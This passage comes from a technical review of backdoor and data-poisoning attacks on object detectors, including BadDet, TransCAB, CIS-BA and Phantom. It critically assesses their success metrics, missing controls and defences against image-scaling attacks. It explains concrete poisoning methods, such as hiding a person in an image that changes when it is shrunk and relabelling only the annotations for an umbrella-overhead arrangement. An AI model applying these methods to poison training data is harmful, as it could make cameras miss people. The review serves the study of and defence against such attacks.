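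The remaining scores use triggered images and true annotations. Average precision for the target class can fall because the attack adds false detections of that class. When Chan and colleagues chose "sheep" as the false label for every object in an image, average precision for "sheep" fell from 71.3% to 4.9%. The detector may still have found most of the real sheep, but the false ones outnumbered them.

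The mAP over all classes is more informative about relabelling, because it falls when objects lose their true labels. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the regional attack lowered mAP from 67.2% to 29.1%. The global attack lowered it only from 66.4% to 57.3%, although its success rate was 61.5%. If every relabelled object had lost its true label, the detector could have labelled at most 38.5% of the non-person objects correctly. Average precision cannot be much higher than the share of objects found, so mAP should have been around 40%. Many objects probably kept their true label and gained a false one. The estimate is rough, because the success rate pools all objects while mAP gives each class equal weight.

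When a backdoor hides objects of one class, mAP over all classes barely changes. Hiding people lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision for "person" on PASCAL VOC by 49.5 points, but "person" is one of 20 classes, so this lowered mAP by only about 2.5 points. Average precision for "person" is the useful score here, and it can also correct the success rate. YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC had a success rate of 55.3%, so it detected at most 44.7% of people with a confidence above 0.5, yet its average precision for "person" was 51.0%. Some of the people counted as vanished therefore probably still had a correct box with low confidence, which a lower cut-off would have kept.

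### Low mAP without missing objects

mAP can also exaggerate disappearance. Suppose an image set contains ten people and the detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.90. It also draws a misplaced box beside each person with a confidence of 0.95. Ranked by confidence, the ten errors come first and the ten correct boxes second. Precision never rises above 10 out of 20, so average precision is 50%, although nobody has vanished.

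Many papers average mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the correct boxes are slightly off, with an IoU of 0.72, they pass only the lowest five, and the score halves again, to 25%. A second box on the same object also counts as an error, as does an extra "dog" label on a bear.

Dunnett and colleagues found such duplicate and stray boxes when they retrained detectors with Luo and colleagues' zero-size boxes. The table compares the resulting mAP on triggered COCO images with the share of objects that vanished, for the zero-size boxes and for the training penalty in *BadDet+*.

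| Detector | Zero-size boxes, triggered mAP | Zero-size boxes, objects hidden | Penalty, triggered mAP | Penalty, objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9 | 28.7% | 0.3 | 97.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44.4% | 0.1 | 98.5% |
| DINO | 0.2 | 97.9% | 0.9 | 97.6% |

The zero-size method nearly disables all three detectors as measured by mAP, but a count of individual objects shows that it fails to hide most objects from FCOS and more than half from Faster R-CNN. The mAP test images had a trigger on every object, while the images for the other test had a trigger on only one object at a time. Some of the gap could therefore arise because many triggers together hide objects better than one.

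The zero-size boxes also harmed Faster R-CNN on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 20.4 with them, against 37.0 without a backdoor and 36.6 when they deleted the boxes instead of shrinking them. Luo and colleagues had measured a clean mAP of 36.9 with the zero-size boxes at a poisoning rate of 5%. Dunnett and colleagues describe the original setting as 25%, so heavier poisoning may explain part of the drop.

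### Is the true label still there?

A detector can report a relabelled object under its true label as well, so Dunnett and colleagues add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class with an IoU of at least 0.5. An attacker who wants to replace a label needs a high ASR and a low TDR.

The regional attack from *BadDet* shows why both are necessary. On COCO with the FCOS detector, its ASR was 99.45% and its TDR was 75.94%. These add up to 175.39%, so at least 75.39% of the objects must have had both labels. The detector fully replaced the true label on at most 24.06%.

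TDR has its own weakness, since it may count a "car" box with a confidence of 0.1 as much as one with 0.9. Indirect evidence suggests that low-confidence boxes did count. In one test on traffic signs, a Faster R-CNN detector on which the zero-size method had failed missed 0.00% of the triggered signs, although its clean mAP was only about 50. A detector of that quality would normally miss some signs at a confidence cut-off of 0.5. If low-confidence boxes did count, some of the surviving labels on FCOS might never reach the software that uses the detector. Reporting TDR at several confidence cut-offs would settle this.

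The IoU threshold seems to matter less. When Dunnett and colleagues raised it for their own attack on FCOS, ASR and TDR stayed stable up to 0.8 and fell beyond that.

### Testing one object at a time

Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on only one object per test image. An image with seven suitable objects therefore becomes seven tests, each recording whether the attack succeeded on one object. Triggers on neighbouring objects cannot contribute to a success, and misplaced boxes elsewhere in the scene do not affect the count.

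The trigger is a square whose side is 10% of the object's shorter side, kept between 4 and 24 pixels. A person 100 pixels wide and 200 tall gets a 10-pixel square, which covers 0.5% of the box. The test excludes objects with a shorter side below 40 pixels, because their trigger would be smaller than 4 pixels. Scaling the trigger with the object makes the test realistic about distance, but the exclusion removes the small objects that detectors find hardest.

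Cheng and colleagues trained and tested their attack with triggers of one size. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated it on Faster R-CNN, it hid 61.8% of objects with triggers of the original size, but only 38.2% when the trigger scaled with the object. Training with triggers of random size removed the difference, giving rates of 61.6% and 61.9%.

Dunnett and colleagues tested trigger position on traffic signs, placing triggers high, low, in both places, or at random within the box. With YOLOv5, poisoning the training data by deleting boxes hid 65.1% of signs on average when training and testing used the same fixed placement, but only 17.3% when both used random placement. Their COCO tests always put the trigger in the centre, because they judged random placement impractical in such crowded images, so those results don't show how position affects success. They write that all earlier attacks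 tested a single static position, but Chan and colleagues had already moved the trigger to random places and found little change.

ASR and TDR depend only on the object with the trigger, so a backdoor that made the detector miss every object in the scene would get a perfect score for hiding that one. Recording how many of the other objects are still detected in the same test image would distinguish this from hiding only the object with the trigger, and would take little extra work.

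### Would a clean detector miss it too?

A patch pasted over a person hides part of that person, so even a detector without a backdoor may miss them. Researchers can measure this effect by running a clean detector on the same triggered images and counting the objects it misses. Cheng and colleagues leave out objects that the detector missed before the trigger was added, which removes hard cases but does not correct for what the trigger covers up.

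A trigger that covers part of an object can cause a large drop in detection even without a backdoor. Qian and colleagues used an opaque picture of a face as the trigger and scaled it to each person in COCO. With a clean YOLOv5, the picture alone lowered average precision for "person" from 75.0% to 60.5%. Their backdoor, at a poisoning rate of 10%, lowered it to 22.6%, so occlusion caused only part of the drop.

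They also trained the disappearance attack from *BadDet* for comparison and reported an ASR of 20.35%. Average precision for "person" was 58.5% on the triggered images, only two points below the clean detector's, so most of that 20.35% could be people the detector missed because the picture covered them. The ASR column is blank for the clean detector, so the figure cannot be corrected exactly.

Their video test does include the control. Volunteers wore a T-shirt printed with the face, and three detectors processed each clip. The table shows the share of cases in which each detector missed the wearer, averaged over three clips per setting.

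| Setting | Clean detector | Simpler backdoor | Backdoor trained for physical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor corridor | 3.0% | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Rooftop, sunny | 2.3% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| Rooftop, rain | 1.5% | 5.2% | 68.8% |

On the sunny rooftop, the detector with the simpler backdoor missed the wearer 4.5% of the time, barely more often than the clean detector did. Without the clean detector's rate in the first column, that 4.5% would look like a weak but real effect, though it could be little more than ordinary error.

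If a clean detector misses a share m of the triggered objects and the backdoored one misses a share a, then (a − m)/(1 − m) estimates the share of otherwise visible objects that the backdoor hides. If a is 80% and m is 30%, the estimate is 71%. The formula assumes that the backdoored detector also misses everything the clean one does. The correction is tiny for the T-shirt in the corridor, but it could be large for the 28.7% that the zero-size method achieved on FCOS. Dunnett and colleagues' main tables give each clean detector's mAP but not its miss rate on triggered objects, so a clean FCOS could have missed some or even most of those objects anyway.

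### Objects that resemble the trigger

A success rate also leaves out how often objects other than the trigger activate the backdoor. To measure this, testers need to run the detector on objects that share some of the trigger's features, such as a shirt in the same blue with a different print, and count how often it makes the error the attacker intended. They should also run a clean detector on the same images, because an unusual shirt can cause missed detections without a backdoor.

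The highest such rate in the 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, 14.5% of frames, can matter more than the ASR to the people a camera is meant to protect. Suppose a camera sees a million people, one of whom wears the trigger shirt and 1,000 of whom wear a similar blue one. If the backdoor hid 14.5% of the people in similar shirts, it would hide 145 people by accident and one on purpose. The 14.5% comes from frames of a single shirt, so the example shows only that a modest rate can affect many people.

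Testing several triggers does not replace this control. Dunnett and colleagues replaced their blue square with green, red, yellow and multicoloured ones but trained a new detector for each, which shows only that an attacker can choose the pattern freely. Showing the green square to the detector trained on the blue one would have tested whether that detector had learned the colour or would respond to any small square.

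## Can the poisoned annotations be correct?

Most poisoned detection images contain an annotation error that a careful checker can see. In the T-shirt experiment by Ma and colleagues, the wearer stands in plain view without a box, and in *BadDet*, a car is labelled "person". In clean-annotation poisoning, every box and label matches what a person sees, so a checker finds nothing wrong with them. Abbasi and colleagues point out that the model must then learn the backdoor indirectly, because no label explicitly ties the trigger to the wrong answer.

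### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over

Clean-label attacks on image classifiers are already strong. They usually add the trigger to images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so the labels stay correct. For example, an attacker who wants the classifier to output "dog" adds the trigger to pictures of dogs. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 20 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the classifier then assigned 95.72% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class.

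Hiding an object has no direct equivalent, because the detector treats a missed object as background, which has no label or pictures of its own.

Another technique for classifiers, feature collision, alters an image until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an image from a different class. In *TransCAB* (2022), Ma and several of his colleagues from the shirt experiment explain that the attacker must know the network that computes the representation, and that this network must not change much afterwards. The technique therefore works against a victim who fine-tunes a known network, but not one who trains from scratch.

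Detection images contain many objects, each with its own box and label. If a picture shows a cyclist, a parked car and a dog, a change aimed at the cyclist must leave the annotations for the car and the dog correct. *Mirage* (2026), which plants a clean-label backdoor in a detector for laser scans, describes these attacks as harder to carry out in detection than attacks that alter the labels.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

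*TransCAB* avoids these problems by making the detector train on a different picture from the one the checker saw. A phone photograph may be thousands of pixels wide, but a detector takes a fixed input size, such as 416 by 416, so the training software automatically shrinks every image.

Many algorithms for shrinking images use only a few of the original pixels. If an algorithm shrinks a picture from 2,080 pixels square to 416 by copying the nearest pixel, it keeps one pixel in 25. Someone who changes only those pixels controls the detector's entire input, while a person looking at the full-size picture notices faint noise at most. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) identifies this unequal use of pixels as the root cause of what it calls image-scaling attacks.

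The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a harmless picture S that makes the shrunken result match another picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. The second is the largest difference at any pixel between the shrunken picture and T, and ε is the largest difference the attacker will accept. A smaller ε brings the shrunken picture closer to T but requires larger changes, which a checker is more likely to notice. Starting from a bigger picture makes the problem easier. At a shrinking factor of 3, the nearest-pixel algorithm keeps 11% of the pixels, so the attacker has to alter a larger share than at a factor of 5. Ma and colleagues could faintly make out the hidden person at a factor of 3, but much less so at 5.

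Researchers had already used the weakness against other models. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied it to classifiers. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a person checking the data sees a road that bends right with a correct right-turn annotation, but when the training software shrinks the picture, the road in it bends left. The weakness persists in newer systems, since *Chameleon* (2025) uses it to pass hidden instructions to models that process both images and text.

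In the lane attack, the whole annotation is meant to be wrong after shrinking. An attack on an object detector instead needs the annotation to become wrong for one object and stay right for the rest. *TransCAB* achieves this by pairing a photograph, T, with a clean copy, S. T includes someone in the blue bear shirt, and S shows the same scene without that person. The bystanders and bicycles are in the same places in both, so their boxes in S also fit T. The checker sees S with every object annotated. The detector trains on T, where the wearer has no box, and learns to treat the shirt as background.

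The same method can relabel the wearer. The clean copy shows a dining table where the wearer stands in T, so a "dining table" box that is correct for the clean copy becomes false when the image is shrunk.

### How far 20 images go

Ma and colleagues used the same training set of 14,041 images as in the earlier shirt experiment and assumed the attacker has no control over training. They tested the detectors on 16 videos of the shirt, totalling 10,798 frames. Poisoning 20 images, or 0.14% of the set, made YOLOv4 miss the wearer in more than 80% of frames on average. The shirt experiment with visible faults had used 552 poisoned images.

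With so few images, the attack's success depended heavily on which ones were chosen. Ma and colleagues drew ten random sets of 20 images and trained a model on each. Clean mAP barely changed, but the ASR was 58.99% for one set and 94.26% for another. They attribute the gap to the weaker set having more people with their backs to the camera, which hides the bear, and covering the six types of scene less evenly.

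The first reason fits the other evidence, since the detector in the earlier experiment also found the wearer when the bear was out of view. The second is weaker because the good set was also uneven, although it included every scene. The poor set had 8, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 0 images from the six scenes, and the good set had 3, 5, 1, 7, 3 and 1.

Ma and colleagues then chose three sets by these criteria and got ASRs of 89.95%, 94.26% and 90.83%. The best random set also scored 94.26%, so the two sets may be the same. Results on individual clips still varied a lot. In the first clip, the three models missed the wearer in 52%, 94% and 65% of frames. The criteria came from results on the test videos, so an attacker who prepared images without those results might do worse.

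Each row of the next table gives the average ASRs of one set of poisoned images on different detectors.

| Input size | Images poisoned | YOLOv4 | YOLOv3 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 0.14% | 91.59% | 86.41% | not tested |
| 512 | 0.14% | 95.19% | not tested | 36.08% |
| 512 | 0.2%, chosen by the criteria | 99.02% | not tested | 83.61% |
| 512 | 0.5%, chosen at random | 98.22% | not tested | 98.34% |

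Ma and colleagues call this transferability, but it differs from the transfer of adversarial patches, which depend on the errors of a particular model. Here the image is altered before any detector sees it, so every detector with the same input size and scaling function trains on the same altered picture. The 36% for CenterNet therefore means that it needs more examples to learn the backdoor, and about 70 images closed the gap. The relabelling version also depended on the detector and worked best on Faster R-CNN.

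### What goes wrong without the clean copy

To test whether the copy was necessary, Ma and colleagues replaced it with a random photograph from PASCAL VOC, which kept its correct annotations. When the image was shrunk, those boxes landed on an unrelated scene. Relabelling then failed almost completely, because it needs a box in the right place on the wearer. Clean mAP also fell by about 3%.

The disappearance backdoor still hid the wearer about as often as before, and clean mAP fell by only 1% to 2%. But when the wearer came into view, the detector also missed other people in the frame and, in most cases, objects such as bicycles. Nearly everything in the poisoned pictures lacked a fitting box, and the shirt was the one feature those pictures all shared, so the detector learned to detect nothing in scenes containing the shirt.

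The ASR did not register this side effect, because it tracks only the wearer.

### Catching the altered images

Ma and colleagues ran 34 poisoned and 34 clean images through *Decamouflage* (2020), a tool for detecting image-scaling attacks. It can shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, or compare the image with a filtered copy. It can also check for the regular traces that altered pixels leave in the frequency spectrum, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns.

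| Test | Poisoned images missed | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, squared error, first threshold | 38.2% | 17.6% |
| Shrink and enlarge, squared error, higher threshold | 44.1% | 0% |
| Shrink and enlarge, structural similarity | 76.4% | 17.6% |
| Filtering, either measure | 100% | 0% |
| Frequency traces | 29.4% | 55.9% |

They conclude that the tool is ineffective and attribute this to the clean copy. The poisoned picture and its enlarged version differ only where the hidden person stands, so comparing the whole images shows little change.

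That conclusion is too pessimistic for a defender who wants to know whether a dataset is poisoned. With the higher threshold, the tool caught 19 of the 34 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate it would catch about 11 of the 20 poisoned images in the training set, and finding one is enough to show that the dataset is poisoned. However, 34 clean images are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1%, the tool would also flag about 140 harmless images, which a person could still check in an afternoon.

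Quiring and colleagues later built better tests for small hidden changes. On pictures with a small hidden trigger, most older methods did no better than guessing, while the four new ones were 76% to 90% accurate. The strongest looks for peaks at predictable places in the frequency spectrum, which appear because the attacker must alter pixels at regular intervals. Their hidden square covered less than 0.5% of the shrunken picture. A person usually covers more, so *TransCAB* images might be easier to catch, though Quiring and colleagues did not test such a case.

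An attacker who knows about the test can evade it. When Quiring and colleagues damped the frequencies that the strongest method examines, that method's accuracy on small triggers fell from 87% to about 49%, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Methods that compare small areas of the picture should be harder to evade, but they were less accurate to begin with, and an attacker might spread the trigger over several areas.

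### Blocking the switch

Preventing the attack is easier than detecting it, because the defender only has to make the software use different pixels when it shrinks the picture. Ma and colleagues propose two steps that anyone can take, one of which is to train at an unusual input size. If the attacker prepared a picture to be shrunk to 416 pixels and the software shrinks it to 448, the hidden person does not appear properly.

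The other option is to shrink each picture to a random intermediate size and then to the input size. The first resize mixes up the planted pixels before the second can pick them out. The intermediate width and height should not be whole multiples of the input size, because a few attacks might survive if they are. Ma and colleagues state that experiments confirmed the method, but they give no figures.

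*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that a classifier with a different input size almost never recognised the hidden picture in doctored images, but also became worse at recognising the visible one. An unusual input size may therefore block the backdoor and still leave some noise in the training data. Antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels as a picture shrinks, made the attack fail almost every time. Area scaling works on the same principle and gives every original pixel equal weight, but Quiring and colleagues note that it is slower.

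A checker can also look at the images after they are shrunk. The wearer appears there without a bounding box, so the poisoning is as visible as in the earlier shirt experiment. Ma and colleagues assume that people inspect the full-size originals, which is probably how most annotation checks work.

The attack therefore depends on the input size and scaling function that the victim's software uses. Ma and colleagues consider both easy to guess, since most users keep the defaults. CenterNet normally uses 512 pixels, and YOLOv4 uses 416, 512 or 608. An attacker unsure which YOLOv4 size the victim will choose could prepare 20 images for each, about 60 in total, or 0.42% of the training set. Ma and colleagues report no test of such a mixture.

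The scaling function may be a bigger obstacle. Ma and colleagues list linear scaling in the image library Pillow among the common settings, but nearest-pixel scaling is the only Pillow mode among the vulnerable functions that Quiring and colleagues test. A victim who uses Pillow's linear mode would probably be safe without knowing it. Quiring and colleagues mention that an attacker can work out a running model's settings by sending it test images, but someone who poisons a dataset usually has to act before the victim's model exists.

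Random rescaling during training might also interfere. Ma and colleagues used it on their own detectors, but do not state whether it came before or after the images were shrunk to a fixed size. Randomly rescaling the original picture would have much the same effect as the intermediate resize they recommend as a defence.

### Triggers in empty space

Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack leaves the annotations correct in both the full-size picture and the shrunken one. It places small patches of coloured noise in parts of the picture that contain no annotated object. The attacker changes no boxes, hides no objects, and needs no knowledge of the victim's detector or software. The method does not manipulate the network's internal representations, although *Mirage* describes it as feature collision.

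The attack relies on the rule that regions without an annotated object have a target score of zero. A patch on a bare wall always lies in such a region, so the network can learn to associate the patch with background. When the patch later appears on a bear or a stop sign, that association lowers the confidence of the boxes around it. Because the association is with background in general, the patch can hide an object of any class.

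The pressure to learn this is much weaker than with the shirt. Cheng and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the score and its target. A detector that gives a bare wall a score of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 0.0004, while a score of 0.95 on a person without a box incurs one of about 0.9. The network probably has to learn the patch early in training, before its background scores have settled. Cheng and colleagues found that the ASR was already very high after one pass through the training images. Their own explanation is that much of the background consists of simple textures, such as brick or sky, which resemble a simple patch.

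To produce phantom objects, Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the middle of real objects of the target class, whose boxes are already correct. The detector learns to treat the patch as a sign of that class and later reports an object around a patch that appears alone. They chose hair dryers as the target class, which are so rare in COCO that adding the patch to every one altered only 0.16% of the images.

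| Detector | Images poisoned to hide objects | Objects hidden | Hidden from a clean detector | Phantom hair dryers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% |

Clean mAP fell by less than one point in every case. When one model contained both backdoors, each with its own trigger, they succeeded 92.0% and 98.7% of the time. After Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on 21,000 clean images, it still hid more than 90% of triggered objects and produced phantoms nearly every time.

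The 100% poisoning rates for DETR and Faster R-CNN mean that every training image had patches, which someone who contributes a few pictures to a shared dataset could not achieve. The attack on YOLOv3 needed far fewer patched images. Its attack success rate was 92.6% when 5% of the images had patches, but only 43.9% at 1%.

Poisoned images can look suspicious even when their annotations are correct. The main experiment put five opaque noise patches in each poisoned image, and a checker who kept seeing them would probably ask what they were. A single patch per image, or patches at half opacity, hid about 99% of objects from the detector, but those tests poisoned every image, so they do not show that sparse or faint patches would work when only 5% of images are poisoned.

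The phantom results are strong but cover only rare objects. Toasters and scissors worked as well as hair dryers, with rates of 98.3% and 99.6%. Cheng and colleagues motivate the attack with a phantom person on a motorway, but report no test with "person" as the target. People are much more common in COCO than hair dryers, so adding a patch to every person would mean altering a large share of the dataset. Patching only some people might be enough, but the detector would then also train on many people without a patch, and might rely on the patch less.

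### When the trigger changes size

Cheng and colleagues tested disappearance only on objects at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger, which means at least 150 by 150 pixels for a 30-by-30-pixel patch. This ensures that the patch isn't simply covering the object, but it also excludes small and distant objects, for which a trigger would look small too.

Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on COCO with their blue square. The drop described earlier for Faster R-CNN, when the trigger scales with the object, also occurred on two other detectors.

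| Detector | Fixed size in training and test | Fixed in training, scaled in test | Random in training, scaled in test | Clean mAP, no backdoor | Clean mAP, fixed training | Clean mAP, random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% | 55.2% | 39.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 37.0 | 35.7 | 35.1 |
| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% | 79.9% | 50.4 | 44.1 | 38.5 |

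When the trigger scaled with the object, the attack hid only 32% to 38% of objects. Training with triggers of random sizes made the attack effective again, and its success rate on DINO rose to nearly 80%. But this also lowered DINO's clean mAP by 12 points, a drop that a buyer who knew the model's usual score would notice.

The lower rates do not mean the original figures were wrong, because the two studies used different triggers and mostly different detectors. Both tested Faster R-CNN, where the attacks hid 77.0% of objects for Cheng and colleagues and 61.8% for Dunnett and colleagues at a fixed size. Dunnett and colleagues also counted much smaller objects, which probably explains part of the difference.

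Dunnett and colleagues consider poisoned data alone unreliable for hiding objects, but they did not retest *TransCAB*, which used only poisoned data and hid the wearer in about 90% of frames. Its trigger covers most of a person's torso and has to hide only one class of object, while the blue square spans a tenth of the object's shorter side and has to work on any class. Their conclusion holds for the small patches they tried, but poisoned data alone can evidently be enough when the trigger is a large garment.

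## Can two ordinary objects together be the trigger?

A trigger can also be a relation between everyday objects, such as an umbrella above a person or a car behind a pedestrian. The attacker then needs no patch or special garment. Large datasets already contain many such arrangements, so the attacker may only need to change the annotations of pictures that show the arrangement, without editing or staging any.

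This is annotation-only poisoning, in which the images are unaltered but some annotations are wrong. *TransCAB* instead altered pixels so that the annotations could look correct. The likely attacker is a company that labels images for someone else and can change the labels but not the images.

### Poisoning only the labels

Lin, Xu and colleagues had built triggers from combinations of ordinary features by 2020, in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, but they altered the training images. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, changed only the labels. They attacked multi-label classifiers, which list the kinds of object in an image without drawing boxes. On COCO, their trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light appearing in the same image, as they do in about 1.5% of the training images. They deleted only "traffic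 light" from the labels of those images.

After ordinary training, two classifiers missed the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of images that contained it and both trigger objects. Chen and colleagues counted only images in which a clean classifier had found the light. This restriction matters because the clean versions missed it in 9.6% and 36.6% of cases.

Triggers with fewer classes worked better. If the trigger has five classes, many training images contain four of them and keep their correct labels, so the network learns from these images to go on reporting the target. Chen and colleagues expected the method to work on object detectors but left testing this to future work.

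### An umbrella overhead

Zhao and colleagues moved the idea to detectors in *CIS-BA*. They define the trigger as a set of rules about the positions of two boxes. For a person holding an umbrella overhead, the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width. Suppose the person's box runs from 130 to 190 pixels across the image. An umbrella box from 100 to 220 satisfies the second rule. If the person lowers the umbrella to one side, so that its box runs from 200 to 320, the rule fails and the trigger is absent.

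These rules use only the coordinates in the annotation file, so a script can find every match. In COCO, 1,779 of 118,287 images (1.5%) matched, with 3,645 matching pairs. Zhao and colleagues relabelled the person in each pair as a "stop sign", or deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned pretrained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 models for 10 and 15 passes through the altered data, using default settings except for the batch size.

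People without an umbrella, or with one beside them, keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn the combination. The detector's internal outputs are consistent with this. In an image of three people, the "stop sign" probability on one of YOLOv3's output grids rose only at the person under the umbrella. It did not rise on a finer grid, probably because each cell's output there depends on an area of the image too small to include both objects. YOLOv3 relies on the finer grid for small objects, so the backdoor might weaken at long range.

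The physical test used nine videos with 17,100 frames, or just under five minutes of footage. Six videos varied the lighting, viewing angle and distance (up to 17 metres) while the umbrella stayed overhead. In the other three, the person moved the umbrella in and out of the trigger position. The table gives the average share of frames with each effect.

| Frames | Effect on the person | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
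|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella steady overhead | Relabelled | 99.67% | 99.18% |
| Umbrella steady overhead | Hidden | 99.66% | 98.80% |
| Umbrella moving, rules satisfied | Relabelled | 97.96% | 96.56% |
| Umbrella moving, rules satisfied | Hidden | 95.38% | 95.94% |
| Umbrella moving, rules not satisfied | Relabelled | 1.13% | 3.92% |
| Umbrella moving, rules not satisfied | Hidden | 0.47% | 1.62% |

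Every average with the trigger present is above 95%, though individual videos fell as low as 91.9%. The last two rows are a control with the same people, umbrellas and place. They show that the detectors responded to the arrangement and not merely to an umbrella in the scene.

The weakest video also had the most false activations. YOLOv8 relabelled the person in 10.99% of the frames that did not satisfy the rules. Zhao and colleagues traced the errors to frames close to the boundary of the rules. This was the only video with a second umbrella, so the umbrella's shape may have contributed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose a larger umbrella.

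The same arrangement can affect both objects at once. In a test on YOLOv3 alone, one model relabelled the person as a "stop sign" and the umbrella as a "boat" in 99.99% of frames. A second relabelled the person and hid the umbrella in 97.78%, and a third hid both in 95.41%. Surprisingly, the double relabelling succeeded more often than relabelling the person alone (97.96%), even though it counts as a success only if both labels change. The models were trained separately, so the second false label may have made the arrangement easier to learn.

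### A false box behind the true one

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses overlapping objects as the trigger, but its attack works through non-maximum suppression (NMS). The attack can make the detector report an object that is not there, or relabel, misplace or hide a real one.

In the relabelling version, the trigger is a person who overlaps a sheep, and the false label is "dog". The attacker keeps the sheep's box in the annotations and adds a second box labelled "dog", shifted to the right but with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the first. The pixels stay the same. An extra training loss pushes the person's confidence score above the sheep's, and the sheep's above the dog's.

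Suppose the detector produces these three boxes, all 100 pixels tall and at the same vertical position, and NMS discards boxes that overlap by more than 0.5.

| Box | Left and right edges | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 to 170 | 0.95 |
| Sheep | 100 to 200 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 130 to 230 | 0.70 |

Without the person, NMS starts with the sheep's box. The dog's box has an IoU of 0.54 with it, so NMS discards the dog's box and the output is correct. When the person walks in, NMS starts with the person's box, which has an IoU of 0.54 with the sheep's, and discards the sheep's box. The dog's box is then no longer compared with the sheep's, and its IoU with the person's is only 0.25, so NMS keeps it and the detector reports a person and a dog.

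The other versions change the added boxes. To misplace the sheep, the attacker labels the shifted box "sheep". To add an object, the attacker puts one extra box on each side, labelled "sheep" and "dog". To hide the sheep, the attacker adds no boxes and relies on the order of the scores.

The attacker must control training to add the extra loss. A labelling company could add the false boxes but could not enforce the order of the scores, so *Phantom* is not an annotation-only attack. Its version for hiding objects changes no annotations.

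### Does NMS really make the switch?

The explanation has a gap. NMS normally compares only boxes of the same class, so a "person" box could not discard a "sheep" box. Papernotes' *Phantom*, an unofficial summary of the paper, even states this same-class rule. The worked example needs class-agnostic NMS, which compares boxes of all classes.

The shapes of real objects can also keep their boxes from overlapping enough for NMS to discard one. In an outdoor test described in the supplement to *Phantom*, a car is the trigger and a person is the victim. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall seen from the front, and the person is 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, their boxes can reach an IoU of 0.27 when both are at the same distance from the camera. Moving the person closer raises the IoU to at most 0.33, and the maximum for a car seen from the side is about 0.19. All of these values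 are below the usual NMS threshold of 0.5.

The network may instead have learned to lower the victim's score directly when the other object overlaps it, or the tests may have used a much lower threshold. Comparing the boxes before and after NMS would settle this. The attack fails on DETR, which has no NMS. This supports the original explanation, though DETR differs from the YOLO models in many other ways. Despite this failure, the supplement calls the method "highly architecture-agnostic".

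### What the tests of *Phantom* measured

The table shows the success rates that Huo and colleagues report for newer detectors.

| Detector | Data | Relabelled | Misplaced | Object added | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | COCO | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLOv9 | COCO | 81.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| YOLOv11 | COCO | 83.1% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| YOLOv12 | COCO | 89.2% | 83.1% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
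| YOLOv8 | PASCAL VOC | 90.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.8% |
| YOLOv9 | PASCAL VOC | 93.8% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| YOLOv11 | PASCAL VOC | 92.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| YOLOv12 | PASCAL VOC | 98.0% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 96.9% |

All 16 COCO figures are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the test had only 65 cases. If so, 83.1% is 54 successes, with a margin of error from about 72% to 90%. The differences between YOLO versions on COCO are therefore mostly too small to interpret.

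Clean mAP fell by less than one point in every case, but on COCO average precision for the victim class fell by 10 to 19 points in the versions that misplace or add objects, for example from 75.3% to 60.3% on YOLOv8. It fell by about two points at most in the versions that relabel or hide objects. If these scores come from ordinary images, the versions that misplace or add objects damage normal detection of the victim class, and a buyer who checks each class separately could notice. If they come from triggered images, the detector still finds most of the objects it was supposed to relabel or hide.

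The results that Papernotes lists for older detectors range from 63.0% for relabelling on Faster R-CNN to 100% for misplacement on YOLOv5, where relabelling reached 96.9%. The Faster R-CNN figure barely exceeds the 62.8% of *BadDet*. Huo and colleagues copied the *BadDet* figure from the earlier paper because they could not reproduce it, so the two rates may not measure the same thing.

The supplement includes pictures of outdoor tests with real cars and pedestrians. When a person overlaps a car, one backdoored detector labels the person a "pizza", and another draws no box around them. Huo and colleagues describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but the supplement gives no success rates for these scenes. They also acknowledge that the attack is "highly sensitive" to the trigger's size and location, which would matter in traffic, where both change constantly. Like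 Zhao and colleagues, they report that existing defences failed to expose the backdoor.

### How often would it happen by accident?

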